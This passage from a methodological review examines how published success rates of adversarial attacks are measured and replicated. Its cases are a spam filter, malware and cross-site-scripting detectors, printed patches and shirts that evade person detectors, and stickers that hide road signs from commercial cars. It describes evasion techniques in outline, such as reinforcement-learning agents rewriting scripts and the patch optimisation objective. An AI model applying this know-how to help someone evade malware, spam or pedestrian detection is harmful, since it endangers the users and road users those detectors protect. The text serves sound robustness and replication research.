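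This is a good argument against using TFAdjusted's rate for a spam filter, but it doesn't justify using TextFooler's rate instead. A spam message changed from "free prize" to "liberated trophy" may pass the filter but attract no customers. These experiments also used reviews, so their results are weak evidence about spam, where the only text that has to survive may be a phone number.

Hummel and colleagues tested a spam filter in the teaching study that also included the MNIST attacks. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on text messages and applied fixed edits to a few spam messages: character swaps ("netw0rk cust0mer" for "network customer"), extra spaces, and a polite closing phrase. The filter did not relabel any of the displayed messages from spam to harmless, and one that it had originally missed was detected after the letters were changed. Because the edits were not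 adjusted using the filter's scores, the result shows only that this filter resisted these particular edits on a handful of messages.

For a spam filter, the most useful success rate is an escape rate that counts only messages that still work:

usable escape rate = spam messages that pass the filter and still work on a reader / all spam messages

Without any attack, Hummel and colleagues' filter missed 5 of the 71 spam messages in the test set, an escape rate of 7%, and wrongly flagged 2 of 487 harmless messages, or 0.4%. Suppose an attack got 60 of the 71 spam messages past the filter, but readers could still follow the offer in only 40 of those, and only 10 kept their exact meaning. The escape rate would be 85%, the usable rate (where the offer is still clear) 56%, and the exact-meaning rate 14%. To measure the usable rate, researchers could show people only the altered message and ask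 what they are being asked to do.

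## Malware and web attacks: success counts only if the attack still works

A malware detector usually converts a file into a list of numbers that records its features, such as the permissions an Android app requests or the functions it calls, often with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The classifier receives only this list. A researcher can therefore alter either the list, which takes a few lines of code, or the file itself, which is much harder. Only an altered file can infect a device, but many published success rates come from altered lists. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) note in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that roughly 40 of more than 1,600 recent papers on adversarial machine learning dealt with malware, and that many of those never altered a real program.

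### Changing the features or changing the file

Researchers call an attack on a file's list of features a feature-space attack and an attack on the file itself a problem-space attack. Let φ be the feature extraction, so a file z has features x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the classifier accept x + δ, but there may be no working file z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. For software, φ usually has neither an inverse nor a gradient, so the attacker can't calculate a file from the desired features. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

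A toy detector adds up the weights of the features present in an app and flags the app when the sum is above zero. A malicious app scores 0.5. In feature space, the attacker switches on one feature with a weight of −0.9, the score falls to −0.4, and the attack counts as a success. In a real app, the code that adds this feature may need supporting code that adds two more, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2. The real score is then 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.1, and the detector catches the app. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. Switching features off can be worse. An attacker can easily set "sends text messages" to 0 in the feature list, but malware that makes its money from text messages would stop working if it could no longer send them.

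They give four conditions for a valid problem-space attack:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make the change to a real file automatically. Adding code may be possible where removing it is not.
- **Preserved semantics.** The changed file still does what the original did, according to a stated set of tests.
- **Plausibility.** The file does not look odd to a person who inspects it.
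- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change survives routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

The condition on semantics refers to tests because no program can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way. An attack that "still works" is therefore one that passed these tests, and weak tests inflate the success rate.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, examined how ten earlier Android attacks were tested. Two of the ten studies checked only that the altered app could be packaged again. Most also checked that it could be installed, and some that it started without crashing. None compared what the app did before and after the change. Malware often runs in the background, so a tester who opens the app and taps the screen at random may not notice that the malicious part is broken. Scano and colleagues compare the app's logs and its calls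 to the Android system before and after the change. They argue that earlier studies significantly overestimated their success rates. They are promoting a competing attack, and some of their ratings of earlier work are qualitative. Still, installing an app is a weak test of whether it still steals data.

### One set of scores, two thresholds

The escape rate also depends on where the detector's operator sets the threshold. Suppose a detector scores every file from 0 to 1, and ten of 1,000 harmless files score 0.60 or more, including one that scores above 0.95. A threshold of 0.60 then wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, and a threshold of 0.95 flags 0.1%. The next table gives invented scores for ten malicious files before and after an attack.

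| File | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The same attack and the same detector scores give different escape rates when the detector is set to different false-alarm rates. At 1% false alarms, the detector catches all ten files before the attack and misses three afterwards, an escape rate of 30%. At 0.1%, it misses three files before the attack and nine afterwards, an escape rate of 90%. The attack succeeds on six of the seven files that the detector initially caught at this setting, or 86%.

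A company that checks 100,000 harmless files a day might well choose the higher threshold, because it cuts false alarms from 1,000 a day to 100. Papers that use a classifier's default yes-or-no answer have also chosen a threshold.

### A web attack replicated

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker places malicious code in a web page, and visitors' browsers run it. Detectors try to recognize the code in data sent to the website. In 2022 Chen and colleagues published an attack on such detectors that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and reward. The agent rewrites a malicious script in small steps. It gains 10 points if the detector lets the script through and loses 1 point each time the detector catches it. Chen and colleagues reported escape rates above 90% against three neural-network detectors and two commercial ones.

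Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to replicate this. They asked Chen and colleagues for the code, data and models but got no reply, so they wrote their own code. They used a public dataset of more than 15,000 scripts and harmless inputs, while the original detectors were trained on about 90,000 examples. They also used a different learning algorithm and left out the commercial products, which they could not obtain. Because training is partly random, they trained ten agents against each detector and averaged the results.

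| Detector | Original escape rate | Replicated escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (a simple fully connected network) | 99.73% | 99.73% |
| LSTM (reads the script in order) | 92.04% | 98.62% |
| CNN (looks for short patterns) | 99.24% | 98.25% |

The results agree closely, apart from the 6.6-point difference for the LSTM. The exact match for the MLP must be partly luck, since the two teams used different data. Weak detectors don't explain the high success rates, since all three caught every malicious script in the test set when the inputs were unaltered. Their reported precision implies three false alarms among 902 harmless inputs, or 0.33%.

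Pasini and colleagues concluded that the differences in data and algorithm had little effect. But they suspected that the test was too easy, which would also give nearly 100% for almost any dataset and algorithm.

### What the replicated number measured

Chen and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten scripts still worked as attacks. The detectors' preprocessing was another problem. It splits each script into short pieces called tokens, keeps the 10% of tokens most common in the training data, and replaces the rest with the word "None". If a rewrite turns common tokens into rare ones, the classifier receives a script in which much of the content has been replaced with "None". An agent can therefore succeed by producing unusual tokens, without learning anything about how the classifier recognizes attacks.

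To test for both problems, Pasini and colleagues built an automatic check, which they call an oracle. It inserts a script into a template web page and labels the script malicious if this changes the page's structure. They define the ruin rate as the share of escaped scripts that the oracle no longer labels malicious. They measured it for the scripts as the agent wrote them and again after preprocessing.

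| Detector | Ruin rate, as written | Ruin rate, after preprocessing | Tokens replaced by "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.07% | 97.84% | 44.76% |
| LSTM | 6.34% | 97.31% | 47.49% |
| CNN | 6.36% | 92.57% | 43.85% |

In scripts that no agent had altered, "None" replaced only about 6% of the tokens.

For the CNN, 98.25% of scripts escaped detection and about 94% of those were still attacks as written, so roughly 92% of all the scripts got past the detector and could still change a page. Pasini and colleagues agree that such an attack succeeds. But only about 7% of all the scripts both escaped and were still recognizable as attacks in the form the classifier received. For the other two detectors, this figure is between 2% and 3%. The replicated escape rate is therefore good evidence that the preprocessing was faulty, but very weak evidence about the neural networks. A defender could block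 most of these scripts by rejecting any input with an unusually large share of unknown tokens.

Replication alone did not reveal this, because the new team followed the original description and so rebuilt the same fault. In a preliminary experiment, Pasini and colleagues got a ruin rate above 60% without training an agent. They had built the detector's vocabulary from one dataset and tested it on scripts from another, and preprocessing alone removed most of the attacks.

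They then trained new agents with the oracle included, deducting 2 points whenever an agent's script was no longer an attack after preprocessing. Average escape rates were 98.13% for the LSTM, 97.37% for the MLP and 96.89% for the CNN, at most 2.4 percentage points lower than before. Ruin rates after preprocessing were about 0.1% or less, and "None" replaced only about 2% of the tokens. Chen and colleagues were apparently right that agents can fool these networks, although their own test could not have established this.

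The oracle is fairly crude, however. It counts any change in the page's structure as an attack, so a script that only made some text bold could pass. The same oracle was used to train and evaluate the agent, so an agent that learned to exploit the oracle's flaws would still score well. Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that another oracle could give different ruin rates. A stronger test would run a sample of the escaped scripts in a real browser and check that each still does what the original did. Their code and data are public, so another team could add this test.

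### Android attacks under the same rules

A new Android attack, like a new text attack, often differs from earlier ones in both the changes it permits and how it chooses among them, so either could explain a higher success rate.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, tried to separate the two. Their attack, also called REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning on a surrogate to learn which change to make next and when to query the target. They compared it with three older attacks and with a version that makes every choice at random. All of them had to follow these rules:

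- They choose from the same changes, which all add pieces of code from harmless apps. AdvDroidZero is the exception. It did worse with the full set, so it has a smaller one.
- They learn only whether the target labels an app malicious or harmless, and may ask at most 20 times per app.
- They attack only malware that every detector in the comparison caught beforehand.

The targets cover seven kinds of classifier, three sets of features and two training years, which makes 42 combinations. The surrogates cover the same 42, so there are 1,764 pairings. In the 42 matched pairings, the surrogate and the target share the same combination but learned from different apps. McFadden and colleagues ran everything with ten random seeds. The table gives average attack success rates.

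| Attack | Matched pairings | All pairings | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | −17.8 |
| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% | −12.5 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | −13.1 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0.0 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% | −3.2 |

The row for random choices is the most useful for interpreting the others. AdvDroidZero does no better than random choices in the matched pairings. It gains little from the surrogate there, which probably explains why it loses nothing elsewhere. EvadeDroid has a small advantage over random choices when the surrogate matches and falls below them when the surrogate often doesn't match. Most of the success of these two attacks under these rules seems to come from the permitted changes. EvadeDroid ranks above AdvDroidZero in the matched pairings alone, but the full comparison reverses the order.

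The published rates of the older attacks could still be correct despite these figures, because AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid were designed to use the target's confidence scores and here had to use the surrogate's. Success rates also vary widely around the averages. In the matched pairings, APG succeeds on 99.1% of apps against a linear classifier but on 25.2% against DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. REPLICANT's rate depends heavily on access to the target. Its average fell from 78.8% to 43.3% when it had to finish each app on the surrogate and submit it to the target only once.

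The design does not show how many of the altered apps would work. McFadden and colleagues calculated in advance how each piece of added code changes the features, then ran the comparison on the feature lists. They argue that each change corresponds to a real one and that adding code leaves the malware's behaviour intact. Scano and colleagues dispute this for earlier attacks that transplant code from harmless apps, reporting that these attacks often fail when the altered app is rebuilt or produce apps that malfunction. The 78.8% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of working apps that would escape under these rules. Building and running a random sample of the altered apps would show how far the real figure falls below that limit.

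### Detectors get out of date

Malware keeps changing, partly because its writers are trying to avoid detection, whereas an image classifier can be tested on the same photographs for years. McFadden and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by testing detectors on malware from later years. In the next table, the second column gives the malware that detectors trained on 2021 data missed without any attack. The other columns give attack success on malware that the detectors had caught, over all pairings and mostly averaged over detectors trained on 2021 and 2022 data.

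| Age of the detector | Malware missed without an attack | REPLICANT | APG | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 35.6% | 70.0% | 53.4% | 46.2% |
| 1 year | 63.8% | 78.7% | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| 2 years | 86.6% | 89.4% | 82.8% | 77.1% |
| 3 years | 95.0% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 87.6% |

An attack that makes random choices succeeds more often against a three-year-old detector than REPLICANT does against a one-year-old detector. REPLICANT's lead over random choices shrinks from about 24 points to 8 against the older detector, so an old detector makes weak and strong attacks look more alike. A team that repeats an attack on new malware but keeps the old detector should expect a higher success rate even if the attack has not improved.

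The gap between the two ways of counting success also widens as detectors age. One-year-old detectors caught only 36.2% of the malware before any attack. If REPLICANT's 78.7% success rate held for all the malware they caught, the escape rate over all malware would be 1 − 0.362 × (1 − 0.787), or about 92%. Roughly 64 of those 92 percentage points would come from malware that the detectors missed without any changes.

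The definition of malware affects an attack's measured success rate. Researchers often label apps with VirusTotal, a service that runs many commercial scanners on a file. McFadden and colleagues call an app malicious if at least two scanners flag it. When they repeated the comparison with a minimum of four, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. That 15.3-point rise is larger than REPLICANT's 13.6-point lead over APG, the best of the older attacks.

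They attribute the rise partly to better surrogates, since the stricter label makes malware easier to learn. Better surrogates cannot be the main reason, because the success rate of random choices, which do not use the surrogate's output, rose even more, from 59.4% to 81.8%. A change in the targets or in the apps under attack is a more likely cause.

### What retraining does to a published rate

A detector's developer can also respond to an attack with adversarial training on altered apps. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) tested this on several detectors, including MaMaDroid, which analyzes how the parts of an app call one another. The paper used two attacks that rearrange an app's code and two that only alter the numbers in the feature list. MaMaDroid caught none of the 100 test apps changed by either code-rearranging attack, an escape rate of 100% for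 both.

Berger and colleagues then retrained MaMaDroid on altered versions of just 40 malicious apps.

| Training data added | Escape rate, first code attack | Escape rate, second code attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Really altered apps | 23% | 4% |
| Altered feature lists | 100% | 100% |

A separate summary in the same study implies 21% instead of 23% for the first attack, a difference too small to matter with 100 apps. Retraining on altered feature lists did not help here because those attacks change numbers without regard for what a real app could look like, so they do not imitate how moving code shifts values between features. The results were less extreme for Drebin, a detector that relies partly on permissions. It caught 42% of apps that had disguised their permission requests. Retraining raised this to 88% with apps that were actually altered, and to 53% or 55% with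 altered feature lists.

So an escape rate of 100% can be correct when measured and obsolete after one update. The low rates after retraining have a similar weakness, because Berger and colleagues tested MaMaDroid against the attack it had just been trained on or a similar one. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors over 15 rounds against half of the permitted changes. REPLICANT, now with white-box access, succeeded on 8.7% of apps when it was limited to that half, but on 91.3% when it could also use the other half.

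### Code and data that outsiders can get

Publishing everything is harder for malware than for images, because criminals could use a working attack and the undetectable malware it produces. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on a dataset of 170,000 apps and reported that it could generate thousands of evasive apps at a few minutes each. They shared the code and data with other researchers through a private repository. Berger and colleagues put their code on GitHub but ask readers to contact them for access. Such limits are reasonable, but they mean that a rerun depends on the original team replying to requests, and Chen and colleagues did not reply to Pasini and colleagues.

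Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks and list five as having available code, including the one by Pierazzi and colleagues. They found no available code for any of the ten functionality tests, which check whether the altered apps still work. An outsider might therefore be able to repeat half of the attacks, but would have to design a new functionality test.

McFadden and colleagues had to request code from an earlier team to find out which changes conflict with one another. They describe their own settings in detail, including the learning rates, but do not say where to get their code. Another team could write its own version and start with the 42 matched pairings, since the full study took 379,680 attack evaluations.

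Feature lists are safer to share than malware because nobody can run them. If researchers published them with the trained detector, others could recheck an attack, as they can with saved images, and try another detection threshold. They would need the apps themselves to check whether the malware still works.

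## Patches, clothing and road signs: attacks repeated in the physical world

In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object, and a camera takes the picture that the model receives. The object may be a shirt meant to hide its wearer from a person detector, or a stop sign with stickers on it. The attacker can't set the pixel values directly, because they also depend on the printer, the light, the distance, the angle and the camera. A team that repeats the attack has to match both the model and these conditions.

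### Optimising a pattern for many views

Most physical attacks use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers a limited area but can have any colours. Its size takes the place of the perturbation budget. Attackers design the patch on a computer. They paste it onto many photographs, each time with a random size, angle and brightness, and adjust it to lower the model's scores on average. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, used an objective of this form:

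minimise E[L(R(I, P, θ))] + γ · TV(P) over P

P is the patch, I is a photograph, θ is a random set of viewing conditions, and R(I, P, θ) is the photograph with the patch pasted in under those conditions. The loss L is high when the detector finds the person, and E is the average over many photographs and conditions. TV(P), the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, and γ sets its weight. This term is included to favour smooth patches, because printers and cameras blur fine speckle. The averaging is the expectation over transformation that attackers also use against randomized defences, applied here to viewing conditions.

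The next table gives invented confidence scores for a person wearing one of three patches. The detector reports a person when the score is at least 0.5.

| Patch | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

An attacker who simulates only a distance of 1 m would prefer A or C to B. Averaging over all three distances reveals A's weakness but still ranks C above B, even though C fails at 5 m and B works at every distance.

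Clothing also wrinkles, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people in checkerboard shirts, tracked how the squares moved, and modelled the wrinkles with a mathematical function called a thin plate spline. They also printed and photographed 960 colour samples to learn how printing changes colours. Against YOLOv2, a widely studied object detector, their printed shirt succeeded in 57% of video frames with the wrinkle model and 37% without it. Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines, but found that these made their patches worse, probably by making the optimisation harder. Wu's team used random distortions instead of measured wrinkles, which might explain the disagreement, but neither team tested this.

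### When a person counts as undetected

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "person" and a confidence score. To produce this list, it scores hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes around each object, discards those below a confidence cut-off and keeps the highest-scoring box from each overlapping group. A patch therefore has to push every candidate box for the person below the cut-off, because if it suppresses only the best one, the detector reports the next best.

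Suppose a detector's highest person scores in ten video frames are 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.4, the detector misses the person in two frames, so the attack's success rate is 20%. With a cut-off of 0.7, it misses the person in seven, and the rate is 70%. If a security camera raises an alarm whenever it detects a person in any frame, the attack fails at both settings.

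Studies also differ in what they count as a miss:

- Xu and colleagues count a frame as a success if the detector misses the wearer but finds a companion in ordinary clothes.
- Wu and colleagues require that there be no box at all for a full success, and call it a partial success if a box covers less than half of the person.
- *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) counts a success when no person box has an overlap above 0.5 with the true box. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

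If the detector draws a box around only the wearer's head and shoulders, covering 40% of the true box, the attack counts as a success in the 2025 study but as a partial success in Wu and colleagues' work.

Counting video frames as separate inputs can make a test look larger than it is. The sampling formula from the first section gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for 200 independent inputs at a success rate of 50%. But 200 frames from a few seconds of video aren't independent, because they show one person in one place under nearly constant light. A new video could easily give a rate outside that margin.

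Any large patch hides part of the body, so a control condition is needed to show how much of the effect comes from the pattern. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a plain grey patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision, a score that combines its results over all cut-offs, from 63.6 to 48.0. Their patch for YOLOv2 lowered it to 10.7. When they photographed people holding posters of the patch, it was much less effective upside down, so the detector was reacting to the specific pattern and not just to a busy texture.

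### Three garments made again

Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, remade three published garments: Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, Wu and colleagues' "invisibility cloak" (a sweatshirt), and Li and colleagues' InvisibiliTee shirt design. He enlarged the picture of each pattern in the published PDF, took a screenshot and had a company print it on a shirt. One person wore each shirt on a residential pavement, 2 metres from a phone camera, and turned about 20 degrees to each side. Each video was about six seconds long, or roughly 200 frames. The control was a shirt with a black-and-white checkerboard.

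The table gives the success rate at a cut-off of 0.4, with the average person confidence in brackets.

| Shirt | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard control | 0% (0.83) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (0.98) |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 0% (0.75) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (0.95) |
| Invisibility cloak | 0% (0.84) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (0.73) |
| InvisibiliTee | 0% (0.74) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (0.79) |
| Niederhut's pattern for YOLOv2 | 89% (0.05) | 0% (0.99) | 0% (0.87) |
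| Niederhut's pattern for YOLOv3 | 53% (0.24) | 100% (0.00) | 0% (0.93) |

None of the three remade garments hid its wearer in any frame. Niederhut compares this with a reported success rate of 79% for the T-shirt on YOLOv2, but that figure comes from a digital simulation. His own summary of earlier results gives 63% for the printed shirt. The July 2020 version of the T-shirt paper gives lower figures of 74% in simulation and 57% for the printed shirt.

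Most of the nine 0% success rates for the remade garments don't contradict a published physical result. Li and colleagues never tested a printed shirt. Wu and colleagues' sweatshirt had a success rate of about 50% on YOLOv2, but Niederhut reads their chart as showing about 0% on the other two detectors. Xu and colleagues reported success rates of only 10% to 13%, even in simulation, when they tested a pattern on a detector it was not made for. If Niederhut copied their YOLOv2 pattern, the clear conflicts are the T-shirt and sweatshirt results on YOLOv2.

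The different cut-offs explain part of the T-shirt's result. Xu and colleagues used 0.7, so they would have counted some frames as successes that Niederhut counted as failures. If the scores followed a bell curve, Niederhut's published margin of error implies that roughly 10% to 30% of the T-shirt frames scored below 0.7, which is still less than the 47% that Xu and colleagues reported for outdoor scenes.

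### Pattern size and other explanations

Niederhut suspected that size explains why some patches succeed more often than others. He trained one patch for large prints and another for small prints, then printed each at both sizes. The table gives success rates on YOLOv2.

| Printed size | Patch trained for large prints | Patch trained for small prints |
|---|---|---|
| 35 × 25 cm | 43% | 0% |
| 25 × 19 cm | 22% | 2% |

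Reducing the area of the first patch by nearly half also halved its success rate. But two patches of the same size had success rates of 43% and 0%, so other factors matter too. Area doesn't explain the T-shirt's failure either. Niederhut's copy measured 38 × 20 cm, which is larger than the print that succeeded in 22% of frames and smaller than the one that succeeded in 43%.

He also suggests that the published pictures had lost too much detail. When he shrank the video frames of his own full-shirt pattern to half their width and height, its success rate fell from 89% to 79%, and at a quarter it fell to 7%. This is only indirect evidence, because shrinking the frames also shrank the person and left the print itself unchanged. He could test the idea directly by printing a low-resolution copy of his pattern and filming it under the original conditions.

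Niederhut could not rule out other explanations. The print quality might have been too low, and the printing company had trouble printing patterns at the requested size. He had to guess how to place some of the patterns on the fabric. His camera and outdoor setting also differed from those of the original tests. Distance and angle are less likely to explain the T-shirt's results, because Xu and colleagues found that it worked well up to 4 metres away and at angles of up to 20 degrees.

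The 89% success of Niederhut's own pattern shows that his procedure can register a successful attack. However, he notes that the season and the light had changed by the time he filmed the copied garments. On YOLOv2, the figures for the checkerboard and his own patterns are identical to those from his earlier experiments, so he may have reused the earlier videos instead of filming those shirts again.

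The failed replication is good evidence that someone who prints these patterns from the published PDFs can't rely on them for protection from a camera, but weak evidence that the original success rates were wrong. Testing an original shirt, or a new print from the original file, would help show whether the copy was bad or the attack works only under its authors' conditions.

### Shared test rigs

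Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, removed many of these differences by building a test rig. They put a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen showed each patch in exactly the same position, so they didn't have to print patches or ask people to hold a pose. They recorded from 2 to 9 metres away and from a range of angles, with a blank screen and random noise as controls. They took the highest detection score in each frame, without applying a cut-off, and averaged the scores for each patch.

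The team used the rig to compare its own patches with an older one by Thys and colleagues. The new patches have larger areas of uniform colour, which should survive better when distance blurs fine detail. They lowered the detector's scores more than the older patch did at most distances, but the results varied widely between neighbouring distances. The detector's confidence also fell as the camera moved away from a cut-out with no patch, so a test at 9 metres without a control could overstate the patch's effect.

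A screen gives off light and doesn't wrinkle, so results obtained with one may not carry over to a shirt. Bagley and colleagues also physically tested their patches on detectors the patches had not been trained for, but left out the results because they were not good enough. If other teams do the same, published results will make physical attacks look more transferable than they are.

Other recent comparisons use printed patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a new patch and several rivals by filming from a car as it approached a person with a patch on A4 paper. When the paper was blank, a detector identified the person with over 90% confidence. With the new patch, it missed the person for more than 2 seconds, from 4 metres away until the car touched them, so the car was moving at less than about 7 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car would cover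 those 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, and it would matter much more whether the detector had detected the person from farther away.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports tests on 30 printed patches, photographed at five light levels, three distances and various angles. The 540 frames average 18 per patch, or barely more than one for each combination of light and distance. The study found that PAD, a defence that did well in digital tests, did worse than many others in physical tests because it often misidentified people as patches.

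Comparisons can also change the attack being tested. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) tiled older patches across the whole garment, because the success of a single patch drops sharply when the viewing angle changes. This makes the comparison with a full-garment design fairer, but it does not replicate the older patches' original results.

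### From stop-sign stickers to commercial cars

Early work on road signs showed that an attack's success depends heavily on the model under attack. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, described black and white stickers that made a classifier misread a real stop sign. The attack produced the intended wrong label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car.

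Lu and colleagues then tested standard object detectors on data from the original team and found that the altered stop signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). The two findings are compatible because the classifier received images cropped to the sign and only had to decide which sign it was, while a detector also has to find the sign in the whole scene. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues published a version of their attack designed for detectors.

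*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models with three attacks meant to hide a sign: RP₂ (the 2018 detector attack), SIB and FTE. None of the attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original authors.

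The researchers prepared each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Of the four cars, one recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs and one recognized both. This gave five combinations of car and sign, and therefore ten tests per attack across the two surrogates. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, in bright sunlight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The cars recognized the unaltered signs every time.

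| Attack | Success on the model it was made for, original | Same, rebuilt | Success on other models, original | Successful tests on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better on the models they were made for, so faulty copies probably don't explain the failures on cars. The two successful tests both used the stop sign and the car that recognized both kinds of sign. RP₂ prepared on Faster R-CNN and SIB prepared on YOLOv5 each hid the sign on all three runs. The other 28 tests failed on every run. FTE had the highest published rates and had reportedly fooled a commercial car before, but it failed on all four cars here. The original paper does not identify the car it fooled, so nobody can check whether the difference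 is due to the car model.

Each test had only three runs, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. Such an attack would be extremely unlikely to fail in all 28 tests, so the low overall rate of 6.7% is much better supported than a 0% result from any single test. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous, because they counted all sales of five brands but tested one model from each of four brands.

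### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is a major reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to a parked car for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed or responded to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once.

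Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign must work all five times, so an 80% success rate per chance gives an overall rate of 0.8⁵, or 33%. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so a 20% success rate per chance gives an overall rate of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

For a real approach, Wang and colleagues divide the distance d into n segments and measure the hiding rate fᵢ in each. If v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to memorize a sign, their estimate of overall success is:

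success over the whole approach = Π fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

Over 30 metres, the RP₂ attack hid the stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames from a detector whose internals the attacker could read, but the formula gives a success rate of only 6.6% for the whole approach. The same calculation lowers the rate for the SIB attack from 87.1% to 45.1%, and for FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%.

The formula treats each chance to detect the sign as independent. If the same glare or angle affects several chances in a row, a hiding attack could do better than the formula predicts. The predicted overall success rate also rises with speed. Over 30 metres, with t at 1 second and a hiding rate of 80% throughout, it is 5% at 5 miles per hour and 61% at 30 miles per hour. The slow tests may therefore have made the attacks look less dangerous than they would be on the road.

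Memory can't explain all the failures either. One car did not remember signs yet resisted all six stop-sign tests, and the car that both attacks fooled did remember them. An obvious alternative is that the attacks transferred poorly from the surrogate model to the cars' unknown models. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the cars' software to find out which explanation was right.

### What a physical test has to report

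The failed garment replication shows how much a second team has to guess when it has only the published paper. To repeat a physical test properly, it needs:

- **The print file** at full resolution, with the colour settings. A picture in a PDF may have lost detail that the attack depends on.
- **The printed object**: its size in centimetres, the material, the printer, and where the pattern goes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), for example, gives a print size of 24 × 24 cm.
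- **Distances, angles and movement**, with a separate success rate for each condition. The 2026 patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, which says little about a camera across the street.
- **The lighting**, preferably measured in lux, as Wang and colleagues did, since "outdoors" can mean bright sun or a dark afternoon.
- **The camera and the detector**, including image resolution, compression, the exact model weights and the confidence cut-off.
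- **The people in the test.** The 2023 clothing study used three actors between 175 and 178 cm tall, so its results might not hold for a child or a much shorter adult.
- **Controls filmed in the same session**: no pattern, a blank or random pattern of the same size, and ideally a pattern already known to work.
- **Every frame**, including those from failed runs, with the detector's boxes and scores. Other researchers can then apply a different cut-off or definition of success without printing anything. If the wearers do not consent to publication of the video, the scores for every frame would still allow a check of the cut-off.
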